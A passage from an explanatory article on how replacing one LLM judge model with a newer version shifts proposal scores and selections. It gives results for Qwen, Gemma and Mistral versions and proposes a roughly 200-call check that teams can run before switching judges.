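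score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each quality, b is the judge's general generosity, and g turns the result into a score. If only b changes, all the proposals' scores rise or fall together, and the team can adjust its passing mark to compensate. If w changes, some proposals overtake others, and adjusting the passing mark cannot restore the old order. If g becomes too flat, almost everything gets the same score, so the scores no longer separate good work from bad.

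The next table gives the change in average score in standard deviations. It also shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed when the new version replaced the old one, and how much of that change exceeded the disagreement between repeated runs of the same version.

| Replacement | Average score | Change in the top 30% | Beyond a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
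| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly no change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

In these results, newer judges were not always stricter. Mistral's 59% looks the most dramatic, but its older version was already very inconsistent. Although Gemma's average barely changed, replacing the older version with the newer one changed far more of the selection than a rerun did. The newer version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, and these changes largely canceled out in the average.

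The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists separated good proposals from flawed ones slightly better than the old model's did. Paraphrasing the scoring prompt restored some of the variation in the new model's scores but made no difference to the old model, so a team that had tested both wordings on the old model would have found nothing wrong. The new model's scores didn't lose their variation when it judged code reviews, so a test on one kind of work may not apply to another.

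Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on known cases before a team switches judges. It asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the scores fall on one value, or does the judge barely separate good work from flawed work? If so, don't use the new judge.
2. Do the old and new judges rank the work less consistently than either does when it repeats its own scoring? If so, rescore earlier work with the new judge or keep the old one.
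3. Do the judges disagree about whether more than 10% of the cases pass? If so, use the known cases to adjust the new judge's scores.

They chose these limits after seeing some of the results, then tested them on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the 48 known cases, GPT-5.5 was stricter, and the two models disagreed about whether 12.5% of the proposals met the passing mark, so the third rule applied. On a larger set, the models disagreed on 33%, and the adjustment reduced this to 19%. The 48-case check identified the right problem but greatly underestimated how many decisions would change.

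A team should therefore record the judge model and its settings with each version of the standard, as on the Judge Card that Weng and colleagues designed. It should also rerun the known cases when the standard or the model changes.
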